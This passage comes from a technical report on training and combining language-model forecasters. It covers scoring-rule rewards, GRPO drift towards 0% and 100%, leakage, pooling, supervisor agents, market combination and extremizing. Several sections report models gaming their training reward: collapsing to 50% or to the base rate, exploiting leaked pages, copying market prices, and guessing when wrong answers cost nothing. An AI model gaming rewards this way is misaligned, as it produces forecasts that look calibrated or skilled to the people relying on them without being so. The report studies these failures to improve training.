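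The record also has to match the forecasts it is meant to correct. Once the model starts giving 68% instead of 80%, its old hit rates no longer describe its new forecasts, and a new version of the model may have different faults. Leakage can reverse the correction. If later information has pushed the model's past forecasts towards the right answers, those forecasts will look too cautious, and the record will make the model more confident on live questions, where later information isn't available.

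Experiments with related prompts are not very encouraging, though none gave a model its own hit rates. GPT-5.4's estimates stayed skewed in the same direction after a warning about optimism, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that a warning about overconfidence made no difference. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better forecasting prompts and found that the prompts barely affected performance. A numerical record might still work better than a general warning, because it shows how large the correction should be.

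### One step of training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. In the comparison of scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues, training works as follows for each question:

1. The model receives a question and news from before the forecast date.
2. It answers eight times, each time with its own reasoning and probability.
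3. A scoring rule compares each probability with the outcome and gives it a reward.
4. The training program subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each one. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Each step used 32 questions, and training ran for 200 steps, so the model made about 51,000 forecasts.

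Suppose the model makes four forecasts for an event whose true probability is 60%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. These are the advantages:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.255 | +0.245 | −0.055 |
| 50% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.025 |
| 60% | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.035 |
| 80% | +0.195 | −0.305 | −0.005 |

Suppose an AI model gives forecasts of 30%, 60% and 80% for the same event, and 60% is the right probability. Training rewards the 80% forecast most if the event happens and the 30% forecast most if it doesn't. The 60% forecast earns the highest reward only on average, over many similar questions. People who learn from outcomes have the same problem, but a training program can work through thousands of questions and make a very small adjustment each time.

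### Noisy outcomes

Levy tested how much this noise interferes with learning, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In another, the program treated the right answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. In a third, the reward depended only on whether the model used the right format.

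After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the problems right when it had learned from the true answers, 65% with random outcomes and 67.5% with only the format, so the noisy outcomes were slightly worse than no information. Models that Levy trained on real resolved questions ended up answering 50% to every question.

These experiments were small, and Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that a flaw in the training method weakens the results. Larger experiments have succeeded with real outcomes. But the collapse to 50% illustrates a problem that Lee, Yang and colleagues describe in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). A model can earn a fair reward on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well. Always answering 50% is safe, and learning the base rate of the training questions works even better.

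Levy also tried replacing outcomes with market prices, which are much less noisy. After training on 512 popular markets, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a model trained this way can't learn where the market is wrong, so matching prices more closely doesn't necessarily mean forecasting better.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used real outcomes on a much larger scale. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 more that a program had generated automatically. The model saw news headlines from before each forecast date. These are the results on 1,265 later questions:

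| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from training, since a single version trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199. Combining seven runs probably accounts for some of the improvement too.

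Better calibration probably explains only part of the model's improvement after training. If the calibration gaps were similar across all probability levels, narrowing them from 0.089 to 0.062 would improve the Brier score by about 0.004, out of a total gain of 0.025. Uneven gaps could raise that figure, but the model probably also got better at telling which events would happen, a skill that calibration feedback did not improve in people.

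The trained model was still much less accurate than the market, but it made a $52 profit in a simulation by betting on one share in every question, compared with $39 for o1. This suggests its forecasts contained some information missing from the price. But even a poor forecaster can profit if market prices have a consistent bias, so the simulation is weaker evidence of skill than the Brier score.

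### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can make forecasts too extreme. It subtracts the average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. This division is harmless in many tasks but distorts a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a model's forecasts for an event cluster around 80%. Their rewards differ about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as they do if it does. This larger difference should keep the model from being overconfident. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so each of the frequent small gains from forecasting above 80% counts as much as each of the rare large losses.

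Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derived the effect for large groups of forecasts. The training pulls the model towards a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is smaller or larger depending on how much the rewards vary when that outcome occurs. For a yes-or-no question with the Brier score and closely clustered forecasts, their formula becomes

log odds of target = log odds of true probability + log odds of current forecast.

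If the true probability and the current forecast are both 80%, the target is 94%. When the forecasts reach 94%, the target moves to 98%. The forecasts never settle at 80%, even though the scoring rule is proper.

Turtel and Franklin's team saw this drift. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with only 7.9% without the division. Many of the forecasts with ordinary GRPO were exactly 0% or 100%, including a 0% chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference, which was unlikely but possible. However, the version without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for this.

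Ye and colleagues trained a larger model with and without the division. The division made Brier and log scores steadily worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Almost all the damage was to calibration, so developers who check only the share of correct answers could easily miss it.

### Which scoring rule to use

Any proper scoring rule gives the best expected reward to an honest forecast, but training never reaches that optimum exactly, so the choice of rule can still matter. In a 2026 comparison, Turtel and colleagues trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that differed only in the reward. They trained each version on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others.

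| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, calibration and discrimination. The choice between the log and Brier scores as rewards seems to matter little for overall accuracy. The researchers trained each version once for the main comparison, then repeated the training for the log and Brier versions. The small differences in overall performance between these two changed from one repeat to the next, but the Brier reward's advantage in information and the log reward's advantage in noise were more stable.

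The reward with extra weight near 50% did worst, probably because it gives almost the same score to different low probabilities. Most of the events did not happen, so a model needs to learn the difference between 5% and 20%.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning that most questions resolve to no. Only 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved to yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. Even the untrained model scored better than the 0.204 that always answering 28.5% would have earned, so its forecasts reflected more than the base rate. But a model that leans towards no could do badly on questions where most events happen. Testing on questions with a different base rate would show how much of the gain depends on that tendency.

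### Confidence in answers

An AI research assistant also needs to estimate how likely its answers to factual questions are to be correct. Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer earns the same reward as "I don't know".

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is correct, and receives

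reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if correct, or −q² if wrong.

The model can avoid the penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, but its reward is then exactly zero. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is above zero if the answer has any chance of being right, and it is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

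The log score doesn't have this property, because its penalties can exceed the reward for being correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward would be 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the model would do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. This isn't a problem for event forecasts, because the model can't choose what happens.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

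| Reward | Correct | Calibration error | Correct, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the model's calibration error was the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier penalty fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. It also raised the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69.

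On unfamiliar questions, the model was still off by 21 percentage points on average. As in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment, some of the training carried over to new tasks but much of it didn't. Measuring calibration error on questions like those used in training could therefore make an assistant look far more trustworthy than it is on other questions.

### Delay and leakage

Most of this training uses questions that have already resolved, so the developers have to keep out information from after the forecast date. Leaks do more harm in training than in testing because, besides inflating the score, they reward the model for finding and relying on leaked pages. The model may then search for pages that won't exist when it makes a real forecast.

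*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model to search for evidence with a tool that blocks prediction-market sites, removes pages and lines dated after the forecast, and has a second model check each remaining result for hints of the outcome. The tool blocks market sites because a model that can see the market price could earn a good reward by copying it.

Outcomes can also leak from one training question to another. A model that has learned who won an election in November can easily answer an October question about the candidates. For this reason, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained on questions in date order and used each one only once. Training a model on the same questions again after it had learned the outcomes made it memorise them and do much worse on new questions.

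Selecting only resolved questions can also reveal the answer, as in the example about Queen Elizabeth. The same team therefore tested only on questions originally due to close before it collected the data.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by training on events that had not happened yet. Every evening, the system collected 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. Three small models, with three to eight billion parameters, searched the web and gave probabilities. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes and used them to update the models' weights.

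After eight days, the researchers tested each model's daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration had generally improved. The models also did better on a separate test with multiple-choice and numeric questions, which they had not trained on, so they had learned more than how to answer yes-or-no questions.

This method can only use questions that are answered quickly. A question about whether a drug will win approval in three years can't be used for training until those three years have passed. Even with next-day questions, the system couldn't find 35.65% of the outcomes on time and discarded those questions, which left about 320 a day. If the missing outcomes are mostly postponed or cancelled events, the model will rarely learn about delays, which are a common reason for forecasts to fail. *FutureWorld* also lets models visit prediction markets, so some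 of the improvement may come from learning to look up the odds.

### Better searches or better probabilities

Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet system trains a model to search for evidence as well as to forecast. The model forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome, searching only news published up to that date, and receives a reward for each forecast based on its Brier score. The training data had 1,028 events and 3,965 forecast dates.

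Many of the questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the researchers used Brier's original formula, where lower scores are better. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training improved the score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 0.731 to 0.626. After training, the outcome the model rated most likely was correct on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6%. Training also improved its Brier score on a separate benchmark from 0.612 to 0.528.

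To see where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model had found before and after training. They then gave both sets of articles to both versions of the model, without letting either search again:

| Forecaster | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the articles improved it by about 0.06. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast slightly better from the articles found after training, so those articles were more useful in general, not just to the model that chose them.

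With no articles, the original model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765. So the model learned, in part, not to make bold guesses without evidence. People learned something similar from calibration feedback, but the rise in correct answers shows that the training did more than lower the model's confidence.

Training on several dates per event also helped. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates may help by showing the model how the same question looks with more and less evidence. They don't reduce the noise in outcomes much, since all forecasts for an event share the same result. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not improve its forecasts, possibly because it received no reward for writing notes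 that were useful later.

Kevin Murphy's running summary improved the same model to 0.671 without any training, which is more than half the gain from AlphaBet. Someone who can't change a model's weights can therefore get much of the benefit by organising its search better. Neither method made this model as accurate as the prediction market. Before training, it typically gave the actual outcome about half the probability the market did, and AlphaBet raised this to about two thirds.

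## Pooling forecasts and discussion among forecasters

Pooling means combining several forecasts of the same event into one. Someone who can't retrain a model can still pool its forecasts by running it ten times, or pool the forecasts of several different models. Pooling helped the Good Judgment Project win the human tournament, and both Cassi's system and Metaculus's simple bots use it. How much it improves a forecast depends mostly on whether the individual forecasts have different errors.

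### Three ways to pool

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast when they are in order, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number. The mean of log odds averages the forecasts on the log odds scale and then converts the result back to a probability:

log odds of pooled forecast = (log odds of p₁ + … + log odds of pₙ) / n.

Suppose three assistants give an event probabilities of 1%, 20% and 30%. The mean is 17% and the median is 20%. The log odds are −4.60, −1.39 and −0.85, which average −2.28, equivalent to a probability of 9%.

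The mean of log odds is lower because it gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the first assistant had forecast 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would hardly change and the median would stay the same, but the mean of log odds would halve to 4.5%. If it had forecast 0%, the pooled forecast would be 0% whatever the others forecast. The extra weight is an advantage if the first assistant has found decisive evidence, but a serious problem if it has misread the question. Murphy limits the damage by keeping every submitted forecast between 2% and 98%.

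The choice between mean and median seems to matter more for people than for models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. For members of the public, about 49 per question, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, the scores were 0.111 and 0.112. The public probably gave more wild answers, which pull the mean but not the median. For ten runs of an AI system, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.1138 and 0.1140. Murphy found that the mean of log odds did slightly better than the ordinary mean.

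### Why averaging helps and where it stops

Averaging can't make a forecast worse than its typical member. For any single event,

average Brier score of the members = Brier score of their mean + variance of their forecasts.

If two forecasters say 50% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. The more the forecasters disagree, the more their mean forecast improves on their average score. But the mean forecast may still score worse than the best forecaster, as it does here.

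To see how the benefit depends on the number of forecasts, define an error as the distance between a forecast and the probability the evidence supports. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

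The second term shrinks as forecasts are added, and the first never does. This is the typical error of the mean, in percentage points, when each forecast is typically off by 10:

| Correlation between errors | 1 forecast | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If forecasts have a correlation of ρ, n of them are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasts share on every question, such as leaning ten points too far towards yes.

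### Many runs of one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much error a model's runs share. They gave 529 Fermi questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and each model answered each question about 350 times. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied from run to run.

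In the median model, shared error made up 90.6% of the variance in errors. By the formula above, thirty answers are therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers from thirty runs reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the runs had shared no bias on any question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Making the runs more varied didn't help much. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased the disagreement between runs about fourfold in four of the models, but changed the error of a ten-run average by only about 1%. The change was small because averaging removes the noise that the higher temperature adds.

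These were small models that could not search or reason at length, so the 90.6% figure doesn't apply directly to a current AI research assistant. An assistant's forecasts can also differ between runs because the runs find different articles, which doesn't happen when a model answers from memory. Averaging the forecasts removes some of the error from an unlucky search.

Averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster, which uses search, improved its Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Averaging ten runs should remove nine tenths of the variance between them, so this gain implies that runs typically differed from their mean by about 7 percentage points, and that more runs would improve the score by at most another 0.0005. On a larger set of questions, Alur and colleagues found a sharp improvement from one run to five and a modest one from five to fifteen. Five or ten runs are probably enough for most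 purposes.

### Different models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of pooling forecasts from different models, and found that their combined accuracy rivalled a human crowd's. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, because those models are long out of date and an ordinary crowd is easier to match than superforecasters. A year later, Alur and colleagues still described the paper as an exception in a field where researchers usually scored single forecasts.

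Different models share less error than runs of the same model. In the Fermi study, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones, compared with 1.1 at a correlation of 0.91. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, for example by overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This could be because they learned from similar text or because of features of the questions.

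Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of the models, but the mixture did not clearly beat a team made only from its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič then calculated the results for all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than a team of the single most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, the team's accuracy depended almost entirely on the average accuracy of its members and little on how much their errors overlapped. If one model is much more accurate than the others, running it several times works better than adding weaker models for variety.

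The FutureEval contests had similar results. In the summer of 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the −0.26 scored by a team of the ten best. A score of −12.08 is what the bots would get by giving 71% to an outcome that the professionals gave 80%. Wilson reports that every team of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, though those differences could easily be due to chance.

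If the 274 bots had made independent mistakes, their median would have been very accurate even with many weak members. So the weaker bots must have shared errors, perhaps because they missed the same news or stayed close to 50% when none of them had found much evidence. Choosing members by their past accuracy avoids this. Metaculus chose its ten bots using separate questions, so their good result isn't just luck on the questions used for scoring.

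### A supervisor that settles disagreements

An average ignores the reasons behind the forecasts. If nine runs rely on an outdated article and one relies on the correction, the mean still gives the nine most of the weight. A model that read all ten explanations could, in principle, notice the correction.

Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster at the investment firm Bridgewater to do this. It works in five steps:

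1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results and can search again before giving a forecast.
2. A supervisor, which is another language model, reads their reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as two different base rates for the same event.
3. The supervisor runs its own searches to settle the disagreements.
4. It gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the new forecast replaces the mean of the ten. Otherwise the system keeps the mean.
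5. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

These are the Brier scores on the 498 questions before the last step:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor rereads the forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

When the supervisor read the ten forecasts without searching, it did worse than a simple average of them. Alur and colleagues looked at its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. Trying to pick the best forecast was no better than using a single run. Schoenegger and colleagues found that prompting a model to propose five answers and select the best also made forecasts worse.

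The supervisor that searched beat the mean by 0.0015. On 3.8% of questions, its forecast was closer to the outcome than any of the ten original forecasts. An average can't do this, because it always lies between the highest and lowest forecasts. This suggests that the supervisor sometimes found useful evidence, although it could also have moved beyond the original forecasts in the right direction by luck.

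A gain of 0.0015 is small for a test of this size. If the supervisor moved one forecast in five by ten percentage points, chance alone would typically change the score by about 0.0014. The score for a single run is also 0.1199 in the comparison of supervisors but 0.1182 in the other comparison, a difference larger than the gain. A single run is noisier than a mean of ten, but the discrepancy is still a reason to give little weight to the third decimal place.

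Leakage is also a concern, since Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. A supervisor that searches for the exact fact in dispute may be especially likely to find a page that reveals the answer. The main leakage checks don't seem to have covered the supervisor, so they can't rule this out.

Murphy tried a similar supervisor and found that it did worse than the simple mean. The result was preliminary and reported without figures, so it doesn't refute the earlier one. The two systems also differed, since Murphy's supervisor saw the agents' reasoning but not their probabilities, and AIA keeps the mean unless its supervisor is highly confident, which limits the harm a poor supervisor can do. But with one small success and one failure, the mean is the safer choice for an assistant that nobody has tested with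 a supervisor.

### Discussion among models with the same training

Teams in the human tournament gained from more than each other's numbers, probably because discussion lets forecasters combine evidence that an average of their forecasts doesn't fully reflect. Suppose two forecasters both start from a base rate of 20%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises the estimate to 50%. The mean of their forecasts is 50%. If the two pieces are independent and the forecasters share them, both should forecast 80%, as in the earlier log odds example.

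This only works if the members know different things. Team members in the tournament had different jobs, countries and reading habits. Ten copies of one model have the same training data, so if they also have the same prompt and articles, discussion among them adds very little information.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested discussion among copies of the same model. Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing its teammates' answers. In teams of five, this cut the disagreement between members by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five members gave the same final number on at least half the questions. But the error they had shared at the start changed by less than 1%. Averaging and discussion together reduced the error of a single answer by only 2.1%, and required fifteen answers instead of one.

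Even that small gain may not have come from the discussion. In a second set of runs, the researchers also had every model revise its answers without seeing anyone else's. The models improved at least as much as when they saw their teammates' answers, but their answers became more varied instead of converging. So the models probably improved because they reconsidered their answers, while the discussion brought those answers closer together.

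Agreement reached through discussion is misleading. If ten separate runs all give a company an 80% chance of bankruptcy, their agreement shows that the estimate is at least stable. If the runs discuss the question first, their agreement shows much less, because they would probably have converged on a wrong answer just as readily. It is therefore worth recording each run's forecast before any discussion.

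Copies of a model that search separately can find useful information that the others miss. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, only one of five runs noticed that the site's maps were fixed images, and its forecast was much closer to the outcome than the average of all five. A discussion might have brought this fact to the other four runs, but it might also have led the one run that was right to adopt the majority's view.

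The AIA results fit this explanation. A supervisor that only reread the forecasts added no evidence and did worse than the mean. A supervisor that searched added some evidence and did slightly better than the mean, but it also had more searches than the other methods. Giving the individual agents the same number of extra searches and averaging their forecasts could show whether the gain came from settling disagreements or just from more research.

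Complicated arrangements of agents have a mixed record outside forecasting too. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. All seven used GPT-4.1 with the same access to tools. Five of the multi-agent systems cost more than the single agent and scored between 2.56 and 11.29 points lower, while the sixth scored too close to it to tell which was better. Multiple agents may be better suited to forecasting, since probabilities can be averaged, unlike computer code, but discussion between agents doesn't guarantee a better answer.

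### Combining models with markets and crowds

People and prediction markets often have information that a model lacks, so their errors should overlap less with the model's. The simplest way to combine a model's forecast f with a market price g is to move the price part of the way towards the model:

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g).

The combined forecast is the market price when λ = 0 and the model's forecast when λ = 1. If the market price is 70%, the model's forecast is 55% and λ is one third, the combined forecast is 65%.

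Combining a model's forecasts with a market's can improve on the market alone, even if the model is much less accurate. Suppose a market gives 60% to every event in a group. A model gives 80% to half of the events and 40% to the other half, and these happen 65% and 55% of the time. The model is off by 15 percentage points and the market by only 5. But moving the market's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's gives 65% and 55%, which are exactly right. This works because the model correctly identifies which events are likelier, although it exaggerates the difference.

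Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the general rule. If y is the outcome, the best weight and the resulting improvement in the Brier score are

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

improvement = λ² × E[(f − g)²].

In the example, the model always differs from the market by 0.2, so the improvement is 0.25² × 0.04 = 0.0025, which is all of the market's miscalibration. The weight is zero if the model's differences from the market are unrelated to the market's errors, however large the differences are.

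Alur and colleagues used 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets to estimate how much weight the AIA Forecaster should get when combined with the market price. The system scored 0.126, the market price 0.111 and the combination 0.106. The system's weight was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. By the formula above, these figures imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 20 percentage points, so it can't have been copying the price.

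The questions came from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. This was also a backtest, so leakage could have produced the same pattern by giving the model information that the market did not have at the time. A live test avoided leakage, and the system scored 0.100 while the market scored 0.111. But the test covered only 64 markets, too few to establish a difference between them, and it did not include the combination.

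On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, combining the AIA Forecaster's predictions with the market price did not help. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 with the price added (lower is better). It had already seen the price on these questions, so there was little to gain from adding it again.

Tiwari and colleagues tested weaker models on a wider range of questions. They used four open models without search, and learned the weights for each source only from questions that had already resolved. These are the results for 4,974 questions from markets, human crowds and statistical forecasts:

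| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Four models combined | 0.0873 |
| Market, crowd or statistical forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Outside forecast combined with the models | 0.0732 |

The best model's score was 25% worse than the outside forecast's, but adding the models' forecasts still improved the outside forecast by 3.35%. The improvement was similar on 1,173 later questions, though that sample was too small to rule out no improvement. On INFER, a site where people forecast world events, combining the crowd's forecasts with the models' improved the score from 0.072 to 0.067 (lower is better). On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the gain was only 0.0004 and could easily have been due to chance.

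Models seem to add most where few people have made a forecast. They received a total weight of 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A busy market probably already reflects most of what a model can contribute, although the study can't show that participation itself causes the difference.

Showing a model the outside forecast first also makes the model's own forecast less useful. When Tiwari and colleagues did this, the improvement its forecasts could add fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The model probably moved towards the number it saw, so its forecast contained less independent information. Good Judgment complains that nobody has explored whether the top ForecastBench systems forecast independently or aggregate market prices "with extra steps". For someone who already has the market price, a system's independence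 matters more than its rank. An assistant should therefore make its own forecast before it looks up the market price, then combine the two.

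## Moving estimates away from 50%

A pooled forecast is often too close to 50%, even if everyone who contributed to it is well calibrated. The Good Judgment Project improved its crowd's forecasts by pushing the averages towards 0% or 100%, and the AIA Forecaster gained more from this step than from its supervisor. But the step only helps forecasts that are too close to 50%, and makes well-calibrated or overconfident ones worse.

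### Extremizing and Platt scaling

Extremizing multiplies the log odds of a forecast by a number, a, that is greater than 1:

log odds of new forecast = a × log odds of old forecast.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, write the same rule without logarithms:

new forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%. A forecast of 30% becomes 16%, and a forecast of 50% does not change.

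Platt scaling adds a second number, b, which shifts every forecast towards yes or towards no:

log odds of new forecast = a × log odds of old forecast + b.

Developers usually choose a and b to fit past forecasts with known outcomes. Alur and colleagues show that the two formulas are identical when b is zero and a is above 1. Platt scaling is more flexible because b can correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, and a can be less than 1, which moves forecasts towards 50%.

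The result of combining several forecasts depends on whether one extremizes before or after averaging. With a = 2, forecasts of 40% and 80% have a mean of 60%, which becomes 69% when extremized. Extremizing each forecast first gives 31% and 94%, with a mean of 62%, because the 40% forecast moves down. Baron and colleagues found that extremizing first worked less well. The order makes no difference if one averages log odds instead of probabilities.

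Extremizing with either formula differs from telling a forecaster to be more confident. It always gives the same output for the same input, keeps forecasts in the same order and never moves one across 50%. Because the order stays the same, so does the AUC, which measures discrimination. A model told to be bolder may change some forecasts a lot and others not at all, and may reason differently about the question.

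### Why a crowd's average is too cautious

Baron and colleagues give two reasons, and neither requires anyone to be underconfident.

Averaging probabilities can pull an estimate toward 50% when forecasts near the ends of the scale are noisy. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three people forecast 72%, 95% and 99.3%. The low and high forecasts are equally far from 95% in log odds, but the low one is much further away in percentage points. The mean is therefore 89%, while the median and the mean of the log odds both give 95%. Extremizing the mean (moving it away from 50%) can approximately undo this effect, and using the median avoids it.

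The other reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose the odds start out even, and three people each find an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each is right to say 70%, given what they know. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had all three would multiply the odds by (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 and say 93%. If all three people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%.

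On the log odds scale, the right multiplier here is 3 for independent evidence and 1 for identical evidence. Most groups fall somewhere in between. If a share s of each person's log odds comes from evidence that everyone has, and the rest comes from separate evidence of equal strength, then for n people

right multiplier = s + n(1 − s).

If three people each forecast 70% and share half their evidence, the multiplier is 2 and the pooled forecast should be 84%. Using the median doesn't help, because the median of their forecasts is still 70%.

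These examples start from 50%, but most real questions don't. In the earlier example of two forecasters whose separate evidence raised a 20% base rate to 50%, the right pooled forecast was 80%. Extremizing would leave them at 50%, whatever the multiplier. The remedy is to move away from the base rate instead:

log odds of new forecast = log odds of base rate + a × (log odds of old forecast − log odds of base rate).

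With a = 2 this gives the correct 80%. The starting point can also determine whether the forecast rises or falls. If the base rate is 20% and the pooled forecast is 30%, doubling the distance from 50% in log-odds gives 16%, while doubling the distance from the base rate gives 42%. For this reason, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends defining extremizing by distance from the base rate.

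### How far to move people's forecasts

Baron and colleagues looked for the best multiplier using 80 two-answer questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. For each question, they split forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise.

| Self-rated expertise | Pooling method | Best multiplier | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
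| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The mean needed a larger multiplier than the median, as expected if noise pulls the mean towards 50%. But the median also needed one, which noise can't explain. The less expert group needed more correction, perhaps because its members knew they were missing more information. After correction, it scored slightly better than the experts.

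The exact multipliers are much less certain than they look. Baron and colleagues chose each one on the same questions they used for scoring, so the gains are somewhat inflated. Their error figures of 0.03 to 0.09 only measure how much the multiplier changes when one question is left out. The usual formula for converting them to standard errors makes them about nine times larger, roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The data clearly support some extremizing, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a multiplier of 2 from one of 2.5.

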